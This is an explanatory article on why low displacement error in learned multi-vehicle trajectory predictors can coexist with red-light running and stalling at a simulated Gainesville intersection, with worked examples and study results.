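# Why low displacement error can hide traffic-rule violations in learned multi-vehicle trajectory predictors

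## How do learned traffic predictors work, and how is their error measured?

A trajectory predictor is a model that estimates vehicles' likely future positions from their recent motion and surroundings. Automated vehicles use these models to anticipate how nearby cars will move, and traffic engineers have begun to try them as simulators that control every car at an intersection. Early predictors extrapolated from equations of motion, while most recent ones are neural networks trained on large collections of recorded or simulated driving. Researchers usually score them by displacement error, the distance between the predicted positions and the recorded ones (the ground truth). This score is suitable for many uses of predictors, but a model with a low error can still produce trajectories that break traffic rules, as Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Generative Vehicle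 Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics*.

### What a predictor takes in and puts out

Ranjan and colleagues trained two fairly typical models. For each car, the fuller model takes four inputs: the car's last few positions, velocities and accelerations (X); the states of other vehicles within a set radius (N); the car's location relative to a landmark such as the end of its approach (R); and the colour of the signal facing its lane (s). It then computes a probability distribution over the car's future positions Y given those inputs, written p(Y | X, N, R, s). A follow-up, *IntTrajSim* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025), added the coordinates of the stop line and a lane map made of chains of straight four-metre segments along the centre of the lane. Other predictors often lack the signal input, including Trajectron++, on which the group based part of its design.

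The output is a distribution because one situation can continue in several ways. A driver approaching a red light may brake early, brake late and close to the line, or in some cases not brake at all. The *IntTrajSim* model represents this spread with 25 Gaussians, or overlapping clouds of probability, for each of the next 20 time steps of a tenth of a second. Each Gaussian has its own weight, centre and width. To get a single trajectory, one takes the most likely position at each step or samples one by picking a Gaussian with probability equal to its weight and then drawing a point from it. Ten samples give ten possible futures for the same car. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to what the cars in the data did next.

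### Two uses

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence in an automated vehicle. A perception module detects nearby road users, the predictor forecasts where they may go, and a planner uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's path. The forecasts cover the next few seconds, a period called the horizon. A moment later new sensor readings arrive and the predictor starts again from what the other road users actually did, so a poor forecast matters only through its effect on the planner's decision.

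Simulation is more demanding for the same model, because its predictions become the traffic and there are no observations of real cars to correct them. In the *IntTrajSim* experiment, the model drove 1,026 vehicles through a signalised intersection over 4,000 simulated seconds, just over an hour, controlling each one from shortly after it entered until it left. A road authority can use such a simulation to test changes to the signal timing or the flow of arriving cars, which it can't do with a fixed set of recordings. Developers of automated vehicles also want simulated traffic for testing their software, though their simulations tend to be much shorter.

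*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a competition run by the automated-driving company Waymo, gives forecasting and simulation different aims. A forecaster should place cars accurately and cover the manoeuvres they might make. A simulator should reproduce the full distribution of human driving behaviour, both common and rare. The models used for the two tasks are often the same, since most entrants to the 2023 competition built on existing forecasting methods.

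### The error measures

Write y(t) for the recorded position of a car at time step t, ŷ(t) for the predicted position, T for the number of predicted steps, and ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖ for the straight-line distance between the two. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

ADE = (1/T) × ( ‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖ + ‖ŷ(2) − y(2)‖ + … + ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖ )

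FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) credits both measures to a 2009 paper by Pellegrini and colleagues. For example, a car might travel straight ahead at 10 metres per second, while the prediction has it speeding up slightly and drifting left. The first coordinate runs along the road and the second across it, both in metres.

| Time | Recorded position | Predicted position | Distance |
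|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (10.5, 0) | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (21, 0) | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (31.5, 2) | 2.5 m |
| 4 s | (40, 0) | (43, 4) | 5.0 m |

The distances add up to 9 metres, so the ADE is 9/4 = 2.25 metres, and the FDE is 5 metres. Errors usually grow with time, so an ADE or FDE means little without its time horizon. If the same prediction were cut off after two seconds, its ADE would be 0.75 metres. Definitions also vary slightly. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for ADE that squares the distances, averages them and takes the root, which would give 2.85 metres here instead of 2.25. The paper also notes that these measures only cover position, not speed or the direction the car is facing.

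A model that outputs a distribution can produce many trajectories, but the recording contains only one to compare them with. The common solution is to draw K samples, compute the ADE of each, and keep the smallest, which is called minADE.

minADE(K) = the smallest of ADE(1), ADE(2), …, ADE(K)

Suppose the model in the example produced two more samples, one that stays in its lane but lags slightly, with an ADE of 1.25 metres, and one that turns off into a side street, with an ADE of 8.5 metres. The minADE over the three samples is then 1.25 metres, while their average ADE is 4 metres. Taking the minimum avoids penalising a model for proposing a turn that the driver could have made but did not. Likewise, minFDE is the smallest final error among the samples. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) gives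 1, 5, 6 and 10 as the usual values of K. Some object to using the minimum because the best sample cannot be identified before the future has happened. For that reason, *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average over 20 samples.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the whole distribution into account. If p(t) is the probability density that the model gives for the car's position at step t, then

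NLL = −(1/T) × ( log p(1) at y(1) + log p(2) at y(2) + … + log p(T) at y(T) )

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is low when the model put much of its probability close to where the car went. If a model supplies only samples, evaluators estimate the density by centring a small bell curve on each sampled position and averaging the curves, a method called kernel density estimation. Stray samples then raise the NLL, because they take up probability that could have lain near the true position. However, the NLL still measures closeness to the recorded position. For a single bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, the NLL at one time step is about 1.84 plus half the squared distance in metres between the curve's centre and the recorded position, which gives 2.3 for a miss of one metre and 14.3 for a miss of five.

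### One car in open loop and in closed loop

In an open-loop test, the model always starts from recorded history, and its predictions never affect its later inputs. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a standard dataset for such tests. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, built it from more than 100,000 20-second recordings, totalling 574 hours, from six US cities. They cut the recordings into 9.1-second scenes with ten positions per second. Each scene includes a map of lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, along with the state of the traffic signals. Because most driving is straight ahead at constant speed, and therefore easy to predict, they searched the recordings for interactions such as merges and turns across traffic, and favoured cars with less regular motion when choosing which ones to score.

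For one car in such a scene, the model receives the first 1.1 seconds of the car's motion as eleven positions, along with the other road users and the map. It returns 80 positions for the remaining eight seconds, or several sets of 80. The evaluator compares these with the 80 recorded positions, computes the errors and moves on to another scene. Each test starts from recorded history, so a prediction that sends the car off the road does not affect the next test.

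In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs become its next inputs. Ranjan and colleagues ran theirs in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source traffic simulator that, according to its overview page, models each vehicle individually, with its own route. SUMO normally moves the vehicles by hand-written rules. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* describes the default driver, a modified version of a model by Stefan Krauß, as driving as fast as possible while always remaining able to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes. At every step, the program calculates a safe speed from the leading vehicle and the right-of-way rules. By default, these drivers stop one metre short of the line and do not run red lights unless a researcher enables violations. Ranjan and colleagues used SUMO both to generate law-abiding training data and to test the trained model.

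In the *IntTrajSim* procedure, the same car enters SUMO's intersection, and the simulator drives it by its own rules for 20 steps (two seconds) before the model takes over. The model predicts the car's future, but the procedure keeps only the position for the next tenth of a second, moves the car there, adds that position to its history, and runs the model again. The second prediction therefore rests on 20 positions from SUMO and one from the model, the third on two from the model, and within a few seconds the model is working largely from its own earlier predictions. The same is true for the neighbouring cars, since the model drives them too. A car that takes half a minute to get through the intersection, including a wait at the light, goes through about 300 of these rounds, and one such run is called a rollout.

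Montali and colleagues made this requirement a rule of their competition. An entry must take in the updated scene ten times a second. A model that predicts all eight seconds in advance from the initial history does not qualify, even though its submitted file would look the same.

A closed-loop run of this kind often has no ground truth. If a road authority simulates a signal plan that has never operated, there is no recording of how cars drive under it, so displacement error can't be computed. The authority can still check whether the simulated cars stopped at the line, whether they moved off on green, and how close they came to one another.

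### Why displacement error became the standard

Calculating ADE and FDE requires only two lists of coordinates, not a map or a record of traffic signals. For a long time, few datasets could have supplied the signal record. Of the five driving datasets that Ettinger and colleagues at Waymo compared in 2021, only Waymo's and one from the ride-hailing company Lyft included signal states. Nobody could have counted red-light violations from the data provided in the other three.

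The measures also suit competitions. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) explains that the publishers of large datasets withhold the future part of their test scenes and invite research groups to submit predictions. Every entry is scored in metres on the same scenes, so the entries can be ranked. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey otherwise critical of such scores, acknowledges that they are "scalable and easy to reproduce". A closed-loop test, by contrast, requires a simulator, and its result depends on how that simulator treats everything the model does not control.

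Distance is also a reasonable measure of forecasting error. A planner deciding whether to brake needs an estimate of where the car ahead will be in two seconds, and an error of three metres is worse than one of thirty centimetres. Da and colleagues consider error-based scores often sufficient in scenes with little interaction, such as motorway driving, where the surrounding cars hold a steady speed and the task is mainly to extend their motion. The score they propose as an improvement combines ADE with a second measure and gives ADE more weight in simpler scenes.

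In a 2026 survey covering traffic engineering and computer science, Rahmani and colleagues still call displacement measures the most widely adopted in open-loop evaluation. Some leaderboards now emphasize other measures. According to *MotionLM* (2023), Waymo's forecasting challenge ranks entries that predict one vehicle at a time mainly by a precision score called soft mAP, and treats minADE and minFDE as additional information. But soft mAP also depends on displacement, because it first checks whether a predicted position lies within a set distance of the recorded one.

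When researchers turned their forecasting models into simulators, they often kept using displacement error to evaluate them. Montali and colleagues tabulated how 13 earlier projects, most of them simulators, had evaluated their simulated road users. Nine used ADE or minADE, and ten counted collisions. The table also has columns for leaving the road, reaching a goal and several kinds of statistical resemblance to real traffic, but none for obeying traffic signals.

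## What happened when low-error models drove every car at an intersection?

In June 2025, Ranjan and colleagues at the University of Florida published a study that counted signal violations directly. They trained two predictors on simulated traffic in which no car ran a red light, then let each one drive every car through the same intersection. About 15% of the cars crossed the stop line on red, and about 20% stood or crept in front of it on green.

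### The intersection and its traffic

The intersection is where West University Avenue meets NW 17th Street in Gainesville, Florida, next to the university campus. The eastbound and westbound approaches have three lanes each, the northbound approach has two, and the fourth arm is a one-way street leading out. Cars can make 11 movements, each defined by direction, lane and turn, and the researchers report results separately for each.

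A SUMO simulation of the junction matched the flow and speed of its cars to real daytime traffic and gave the signals a 90-second cycle with phases that respond to demand. It covered 36 simulated hours at 900 to 1,100 vehicles an hour, or roughly 32,000 to 40,000 cars.

The training data contained no violations, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of an experiment with recorded traffic. Real drivers sometimes run red lights, and a model trained on their driving might do so because it learned it from the data.

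### Two models and one closed-loop run

The fuller of the two models, which the researchers call the improved model, is a conditional variational autoencoder. A network of this kind learns to sort possible futures into a fixed number of types and to predict a different distribution of positions for each type. The type is a hidden variable z, here with 25 possible values. Nobody labels the types in advance, though in principle one could come to stand for braking at the line and another for driving on. If x is everything the model receives about a car and y is the car's future path, the prediction is a weighted sum over the 25 types:

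p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

During training, one part of the network has access to the car's true future and estimates which type occurred, written q(z | x, y). Another part learns to make the same estimate from the past alone, p(z | x). Training maximises

average of log p(y | x, z) − β × KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

The logarithm is high when the model gave a high probability to what the car did. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two estimates of the type differ, and the constant β sets the weight of that difference. When the model drives, the future is unknown, so only p(z | x) is available.

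The model receives the signal's colour at every step of the car's recent history, so the input shows when the light changed from green to red. The model sums the states of neighbouring vehicles, which lets it handle any number of them. The position input divides each route into three stretches, the approach, the crossing and the exit. It gives the coordinates of the current stretch's endpoint, the car's distance from that point, and labels for the stretch and the movement. Ranjan and colleagues compare this to how a driver keeps the end of the approach in mind.

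The baseline model follows a 2024 design from the same laboratory. It receives the signal but not the position input, so comparing the two models should show what that input adds.

After training, the researchers froze each model and connected it to SUMO, which still controlled the signals and the arrival of new cars. The model took over each car after two seconds of true motion. The run lasted 4,000 seconds, or roughly 44 signal cycles, and included 1,026 cars. According to the paper's diagram of the procedure, the program sent the mode of the predicted distribution back to the simulator at each step. If "mode" here means the most likely position, the violations did not come from randomly sampling unlikely positions.

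### What the researchers counted

A red-light violation is a vehicle crossing the stop line while its signal is red. Many American intersections let drivers turn right on red after yielding, but the simulated one did not, so right turns on red also count as violations.

A mid-intersection stoppage occurs when a car inside the area enclosed by the crosswalks moves at 8 km/h (5 mph) or less for at least two seconds. In ordinary traffic this can be correct, for example when a driver turning left waits for oncoming cars. Ranjan and colleagues reasoned that their simulation had no such conflicts, so every stoppage was a fault, although the same count flags 44 cars in unmodified SUMO traffic.

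A pre-stopbar stoppage happens when a car fails to get going even though the light is green and nothing blocks it. The researchers based the threshold on how slowly a queue can reasonably clear. One vehicle takes up about 7 metres of road, including the gap in front of it, and they allow 14 seconds for that distance, or 0.5 metres per second. A car 14 metres from the line with a clear road ahead would therefore have 28 seconds of green to reach it. This standard is lenient, slower than walking pace, so the cars that fail it are nearly stationary. The researchers noticed that these stoppages often began in a queue, when a car slowed or stopped behind others, then failed to pull away when they did and blocked its lane.

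Near misses were encounters in which the time to collision (TTC) fell below four seconds. According to SUMO's *SSM Device* documentation, when a faster car follows a slower one, the simulator calculates TTC by dividing the gap between them by the difference in their speeds. A car doing 8 metres per second, 12 metres behind one doing 4, has a TTC of three seconds. For crossing or merging paths, the simulator first checks whether one car will still be in the shared area when the other arrives. If so, TTC is the arriving car's distance to that area divided by its speed.

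The four-second threshold is looser than SUMO's default of three seconds. A driver who approaches a stationary queue at 10 metres per second and brakes smoothly over the last 25 metres starts braking at a TTC of 2.5 seconds, so this stop would count as an encounter. The totals count encounters rather than cars, so the same car can appear several times. The study's TTC results are hard to interpret because there is no figure for SUMO's own drivers at the four-second threshold.

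### Violations by direction

From the baseline model to the improved model, red-light violations fell from 156 to 152, mid-intersection stoppages from 47 to 1, and pre-stopbar stoppages from 214 to 197, while TTC encounters rose from 1,041 to 1,047. Judging by these totals, the position input nearly eliminated stopping inside the intersection, which Ranjan and colleagues regard as an extremely dangerous fault, and changed little else.

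Adding up the movements by direction gives a different picture.

| Approach | Cars | Red-light violations, baseline | Red-light violations, improved | Pre-stopbar stoppages, baseline | Pre-stopbar stoppages, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 319 | 109 | 0 | 21 | 111 |
| Northbound | 359 | 25 | 0 | 136 | 82 |
| Westbound | 348 | 22 | 152 | 57 | 4 |
| All | 1,026 | 156 | 152 | 214 | 197 |

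The improved model and the baseline produced nearly the same number of red-light violations, but mostly in different directions of traffic. All 152 violations under the improved model came from westbound traffic, where 44% of the cars ran the light, and none came from the 678 cars in the other two directions. The baseline's violations were mostly eastbound, where about half of the cars turning right ran the light. The direction most affected by stalling on green also changed. Under the improved model, about a third of eastbound cars stalled and hardly any westbound ones did.

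The difference between 156 and 152 could easily be chance. Even if each car behaved independently of the others, a new set of arrivals would typically change a count of this size by about 11. The increase from 22 to 152 westbound violations is far too large to explain this way. The position input could have caused it, or it could be a chance result of training that would differ if the same network were retrained. One run of each model isn't enough to tell which.

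The 44% includes westbound cars that arrived on green and had no red light to run. Ranjan and colleagues do not report how many westbound cars met a red signal, so the share of those cars that ran it is unknown, but it must be above 44%. However, 69 of the 152 violations were right turns, which would be legal at many American intersections if the driver stopped first and yielded. The remaining 83 cars went straight across or turned left on red.

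### IntTrajSim

The group published a successor the same month. In *IntTrajSim*, Ranjan and colleagues kept the 25 hidden types and the recurrent network that turns them into positions, but replaced the part of the model that takes in the scene. The new encoder uses attention, a calculation that weights each item of input by its relevance:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q encodes the car's own recent motion. K and V encode the neighbouring vehicles, pieces of lane, and the signal with its stop line. Multiplying Q by K gives each item a relevance score, and dividing by √d (d is 128, the length of each encoding) keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of V. The model does this four times in parallel and adds the result to the encoding of the car's own motion. A red light can therefore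 affect the prediction only through the weight the signal receives.

Ranjan and colleagues trained this model on six hours of SUMO traffic. To reduce noise, they limited each car's input to the two nearest vehicles ahead in its own lane and the next two pieces of lane on its route. This suits SUMO's simulated drivers, who mainly react to the car in front, but it gives a car running a red light no information about the cross traffic it is driving into.

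The study adds a count of unsafe deceleration, defined as braking harder than 0.47 g (about 4.6 metres per second squared). It also adds a count of reversing, defined as moving backwards in a lane for more than ten consecutive frames (one second). The researchers added the reversing count after seeing simulated cars do this, usually in situations unlike those in the training data. They also cut the TTC threshold from four seconds to one and rescored the earlier improved model on the new set of counts.

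| Count | Earlier improved model | IntTrajSim |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 152 | 169 |
| Mid-intersection stoppages | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-stopbar stoppages | 197 | 0 |
| Unsafe decelerations | 105 | 11 |
| Reversing | 83 | 26 |
| TTC below one second | 604 | 378 |

Everything improved except red-light violations and the single mid-intersection stoppage. Stalling on green fell by 19.2 points to zero, though the paper's text describes this as a fall in mid-intersection stoppages while its tables list it under pre-stopbar stoppages. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to the more precise description of lanes and stop lines. They attribute the fall in near misses to the attention mechanism, which they think learned to focus on the vehicles ahead, so that cars began braking at the right distance.

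Red-light running stayed where it was. Of the 169 violations, 168 were westbound, which is 48% of the cars from that direction.

| Westbound movement | Cars | Red-light violations, earlier improved model | Red-light violations, IntTrajSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 127 | 25 | 39 |
| Straight on | 115 | 58 | 60 |
| Right | 106 | 69 | 69 |

The number of cars making each turn is the same in both tests, so the two models probably faced the same arrivals. If westbound cars ignored the light, the number crossing on red would depend mainly on when they arrived, and two differently built models would have similar counts. The figures for cars turning right and going straight fit that explanation well, but the left-turn figures fit less well because left-turning cars ran the light less often and the two models differ more.

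Ranjan and colleagues conjecture that the encoder represents the scene well and that the failure lies in the later stages, where the hidden types and the decoder's distribution do not capture how westbound cars behave. They suggest trying a decoder that takes the surroundings as input again at each future step, but did not test one in that paper. Both models failed on the same approach with different encoders and a similar decoder, which supports the conjecture. But the same decoder stopped northbound cars at every red light, and the conjecture does not explain why westbound traffic should be harder. The baseline had most of its trouble with eastbound cars, which is a further reason to doubt that anything about the westbound approach made failure there inevitable.

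In the group's later paper, *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) explain that the figure of 169 came from a version of IntTrajSim with an extra processing step meant to enforce stopping at the line. Without that step, the model produced 175 red-light violations and three pre-stopbar stoppages, so the step barely reduced the violations it was meant to prevent. It also seems to have increased TTC events, which numbered 258 without it and 378 with it. The model's own improvement on near misses was therefore larger than the 2025 comparison suggests.

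### Limits of the experiments

In their June 2025 evaluation study, Ranjan and colleagues state that their models had low displacement errors. They give the formulas for ADE, FDE and negative log-likelihood but no values, writing only that they trained to "reasonable accuracy" on these measures. This is a serious gap because the paper's main claim is the contrast between low error and frequent violations. In *Enactor* (2026), Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues say the study demonstrated that low reconstruction error does not guarantee rule-compliant behaviour. The violations are well documented, but the only evidence of low error for those two models is the researchers' own statement. The evidence is stronger for IntTrajSim, because the group published its displacement errors in 2026, including an ADE of 18 centimetres over two seconds.

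All the 2025 results come from one intersection and one simulated run per model. Cars in the same queue affect one another, so the 1,026 cars provide less information than 1,026 independent cars would, and the 44 signal cycles may be a better measure of sample size. Within the run, the violations are too concentrated on one approach to be explained by chance. It is not known how often a newly trained copy of the same model would fail, or on which approach.

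The training data also came from SUMO, a simulator whose drivers behave more uniformly than people do. Real drivers brake at different points, and some creep forward while they wait. A model trained on that variety might stop more or less reliably, and these experiments don't show which.

The group has since worked with camera recordings, but not in a way that answers this question. *PhaseShift* (Ranjan, Kumik and colleagues, 2026) trained models on real traffic at five Florida intersections, including the Gainesville site. It tested them by having the model drive one car at a time for up to ten seconds while the other road users and the signals followed the recording, and it scored them on minADE, minFDE and negative log-likelihood. The 2026 microsimulation paper also includes an hour of real traffic, but tests it only in open loop. Ranjan and colleagues say this is because a recording captures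 only one course of events, so there is nothing to compare a closed-loop run with. That rules out displacement error as a score but not a count of red-light violations, so the researchers could have run the 2025 test on a model trained on real drivers.

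## Why can a small displacement error hide a red-light violation?

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The driver brakes at a steady 2.5 metres per second squared, and the car stops after four seconds and 20 metres, with its front bumper half a metre before the stop line. One model predicts slightly gentler braking, at 2.3 metres per second squared, so the predicted car needs 21.74 metres to stop and ends up 1.24 metres past the line. Another model predicts slightly harder braking, at 2.7 metres per second squared, so the predicted car stops after 18.52 metres, about two metres short of the line.

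Only the first model's car runs the light, but both models have the same displacement error. Each gets the braking wrong by 0.2 metres per second squared, so after t seconds its car is 0.1 × t² metres ahead of the true one or behind it. Over a two-second prediction with a position every tenth of a second, both models have an ADE of 0.14 metres and an FDE of 0.40 metres. (The ADE is 0.13 metres if one averages continuously over the two seconds instead of over the 20 steps.)

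### The formula contains no signal and no stop line

The ADE formula uses only the coordinates of the two cars. If the stop line were two metres further along the road, the first model's car would stop lawfully, but its ADE would still be 0.14 metres. Changing the colour of the light would not affect the score either. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists six measures common in prediction competitions, including ADE, FDE, their best-of-K versions and negative log-likelihood, and calls them all "agnostic to road geometry".

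Displacement error also ignores direction. Stopping half a metre too far counts the same as stopping half a metre too short, although at a stop line only the first breaks the law. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with automated vehicles' planners in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*. They compared planned paths with an expert driver's in 151 difficult scenes and asked whether each departure from the expert's path added a danger. A deviation in one direction could create a severe collision risk, while a similar deviation in another direction could be safe. Of the three planners they tested, the one with the lowest ADE over five seconds (2.44 metres) added a danger in 65% of scenes, and the one with the highest (2.62 metres) did so in 51%. Three planners with such similar errors can't establish a trend, but the result shows that the planner with the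 lowest ADE isn't necessarily the safest.

The signal does affect the score indirectly, because the recorded driver responded to it. A model that isn't given the colour of the light should make larger errors, and two studies have measured the increase. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) describes a model that forecasts five seconds of real traffic from roadside sensors. Its inputs include the state of the light and the time left until the next change. Removing the traffic-light input raised minADE over six samples from 0.52 to 0.55 metres when all vehicles were predicted jointly, and from 0.76 to 0.78 metres when they were predicted individually. In *Video Killed the HD-Map* (2023), the corresponding rise was from 0.37 to 0.42 metres.

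Giving a model the state of the traffic light therefore lowers minADE by only two to five centimetres, even though the light determines whether a car may enter the intersection. The gain may be small partly because a model can often infer the light's state from cars that are already braking or waiting. Neither comparison reports red-light violations, so it is unclear how many more predicted cars would have run the light without the signal input.

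### An average distance cannot settle a yes-or-no question

A red-light violation either happens or doesn't, depending on which side of the stop line the car is on. ADE is the average distance between the car's predicted and recorded positions. Adding two more braking rates to the example shows how little ADE determines whether the predicted car runs the light.

| Predicted braking (m/s²) | ADE over 2 s | FDE at 2 s | Where the car stops |
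|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.14 m | 0.40 m | 1.24 m past the line |
| 2.4 | 0.07 m | 0.20 m | 0.33 m past the line |
| 2.5 (the true car) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 m before the line |
| 2.7 | 0.14 m | 0.40 m | 1.98 m before the line |
| 3.0 | 0.36 m | 1.00 m | 3.83 m before the line |

The prediction with the smallest nonzero error is unlawful, and the one with the largest error is lawful. A cut-off that rejected the car braking at 2.4 would also reject the cars braking at 2.7 and 3.0. An ADE cut-off can separate the lawful trajectories from the unlawful ones only if it is so strict that it accepts nothing but a near-perfect copy of the recording.

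A short test horizon can also hide the violation. After two seconds, the car braking at 2.3 is still about five metres before the line, and it crosses at 3.3 seconds, after the two-second test has ended. A five-second test would include the crossing, but the scores would still hardly differ, with an ADE of 0.79 metres for the unlawful car and 0.74 for the lawful one braking at 2.7. Sun and colleagues found that errors over five seconds matched the dangers in their scenes better than errors over three, since many failures only become visible once a vehicle has committed to a course. They also found that, within a single planner's output, larger displacement tended to go with more danger. Displacement error is therefore some evidence of unsafe driving, particularly when it is very large, but it can't identify a violation that depends on a metre or two.

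Real models fail this way. In their 2026 microsimulation paper, Ranjan and colleagues tested a version of a newer model, Enactor, that did not receive the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. This version produced 199 red-light violations in the same 4,000-second simulation. The researchers saw that its cars slowed appropriately for a red signal but did not reliably stop in time, overshooting the line. They do not say how many of the 199 violations were overshoots and how many were cars that drove straight through. For the overshoots, at least, most of the trajectory would be close to that of a car that stopped at the line.

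The same paper includes a small example in which the method with the lower average error missed a distance threshold more often. As a baseline for real traffic, it extended each car's motion at constant speed, estimated either from the last two camera frames or from an average over the last ten. Over two seconds, the ten-frame average had the lower ADE, 0.55 metres against 0.58, but it put fewer predictions within one metre of the true position, 66% against 70%. This threshold is a distance from the recorded car rather than a stop line, but in both cases the mean error does not determine how many predictions fall on the wrong side.

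Whether one car goes before the other is another yes-or-no question. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two predictions for the same intersection. Their mean final errors are similar, but the correct car yields in only one of them.

### When a small error does guarantee compliance

However, a small displacement error can't put the predicted car over the line if the error is always less than the true car's distance from the line. *Learning-to-Fly* (2020), a paper on collision avoidance for aircraft over cities, states this in general form using signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. Each trajectory has a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For a rule such as "stay behind the line while the light is red", this value can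 be the car's smallest distance behind the line during the red phase. If the true trajectory has a positive robustness value ρ, any trajectory that stays within ρ of it at every time step also satisfies the rule.

The true car in the example has a margin of half a metre. The gentler-braking model's error reaches that size after about 2.2 seconds, and from then on the margin no longer guarantees that the predicted car obeys the rule. Keeping the error below the margin is sufficient but not necessary, since the car braking at 2.7 m/s² also strays more than half a metre from the true one and never breaks the rule.

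The condition applies to the largest error, but ADE is an average. With 20 steps, an ADE of 0.14 metres means that the 20 errors add up to about 2.9 metres, and the formula allows that whole total to fall on a single step. A car can't jump like that, but forecast errors tend to be largest near the end, and in the braking example the last error is nearly three times the average.

A low enough ADE can still guarantee that no single error exceeds a given margin, because no error can be larger than the ADE multiplied by the number of steps. For a half-metre margin and 20 steps, the ADE would have to be below 2.5 centimetres for each car separately, since an average over many cars can hide a large error in one of them. Over the 80 steps of an eight-second Waymo forecast, the limit would be about six millimetres. The published errors of the intersection models are well above this.

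A more practical route is to measure the error in the margin. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does this to check in advance whether a system will keep to a rule. The method first calculates the difference between the predicted and true margins on trajectories whose outcomes are known. It then subtracts a correction from each new predicted margin, chosen so that the true margin is at least as large as the corrected one with a set probability, 80% in the experiments. In the braking example, the error in the margin would be −1.74 metres for the car that runs the light and +1.48 metres for the one that stops short. These errors have opposite signs, whereas ADE was the same for both cars. But calculating them requires the position of the line and the state of the signal, which the displacement formula leaves out.

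### Averaging over many cars dilutes the failures

Evaluators average displacement error a second time, over windows from all the cars and moments in a test set. A window is a short stretch of recorded history and the prediction that follows it. At a signalised intersection, a large share of the windows show cars standing still, and predicting that a waiting car will keep waiting is usually right.

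In Ranjan and colleagues' camera recordings from Florida, the median distance a vehicle moved between frames was 0.0 metres because so many vehicles were stationary, for example at a red light. The 95th percentile was 1.23 metres, or about 12 metres per second at ten frames per second. If half the windows in a test contain stationary cars and have almost no error, the reported ADE is about half the error for the moving cars.

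Suppose that a model has an ADE of 0.14 metres in most windows but fails to predict the braking in the other 2%. In those windows the true car brakes from 10 metres per second, as in the example, while the predicted car continues at that speed. After two seconds the cars are five metres apart, and the ADE for such a window is 1.79 metres (1.67 if averaged continuously). The overall ADE rises only from 0.14 to 0.17 metres.

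A small improvement in routine driving can easily outweigh the error from missed braking. If the model had an ADE of 0.10 metres in the other 98% of windows, its overall ADE would be 0.13 metres. In a competition ranked by ADE, it would place above a model that scores 0.14 metres in every window and never misses the braking.

Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, found a similar effect in real recordings. They tested five predictors on Argoverse, a large set of driving scenes, and sorted the scenes by difficulty. They measured the share of each model's trajectories that were admissible, meaning they stayed on the road, followed the direction of the lane and accelerated within normal limits. HiVT, one of the models, had the highest share in all four categories of easy scenes but the lowest in three of the four categories of hard scenes. The hard scenes made up a tenth of the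 data, so an average over all scenes mostly reflects the easy and moderate ones. The admissibility test did not cover traffic signals, but averaging can hide red-light violations in the same way.

Sorting the windows before averaging is a partial remedy. In *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles*, Oh and Peng (2019) divided predictions near a traffic light into six groups: three in which the light stays green, yellow or red throughout, and three in which it changes. They argued that a model should be shown to work in all six. Scoring each group separately keeps thousands of cars waiting at a steady red from masking errors in the group where the light turns from yellow to red. Hugenholtz and colleagues also sort their data, but they keep only pairs of cars whose paths merge or cross within a short time of each other. They deliberately leave out ordinary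 traffic-light scenes as uninteresting, so their selection would do little to expose red-light running. Sorting also doesn't solve the threshold problem, because a car predicted to stop a metre past the line has a small error in any group.

### The best of six samples is usually lawful

Current benchmarks usually compute minADE over six samples, according to Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*.

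If a model runs the red light in half of its samples, each independently of the others, the chance that all six samples in a set do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. At least one of the six is therefore lawful 98% of the time. Even if 80% of samples ran the light, a set of six would contain a lawful one about 74% of the time.

MinADE can hide violations because it counts only the sample with the lowest ADE. If half of a model's samples are lawful, with an ADE of 0.14 metres, and the other half don't brake at all, with an ADE of 1.79 metres, the expected minADE over six samples is 0.17 metres. The average ADE over the same samples is 0.97 metres. A simulation, however, can carry out only one sample per car, and if it draws that sample at random, half of the cars will run the light. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* describes occasional "lucky" samples that can make a model's performance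 look better than it is.

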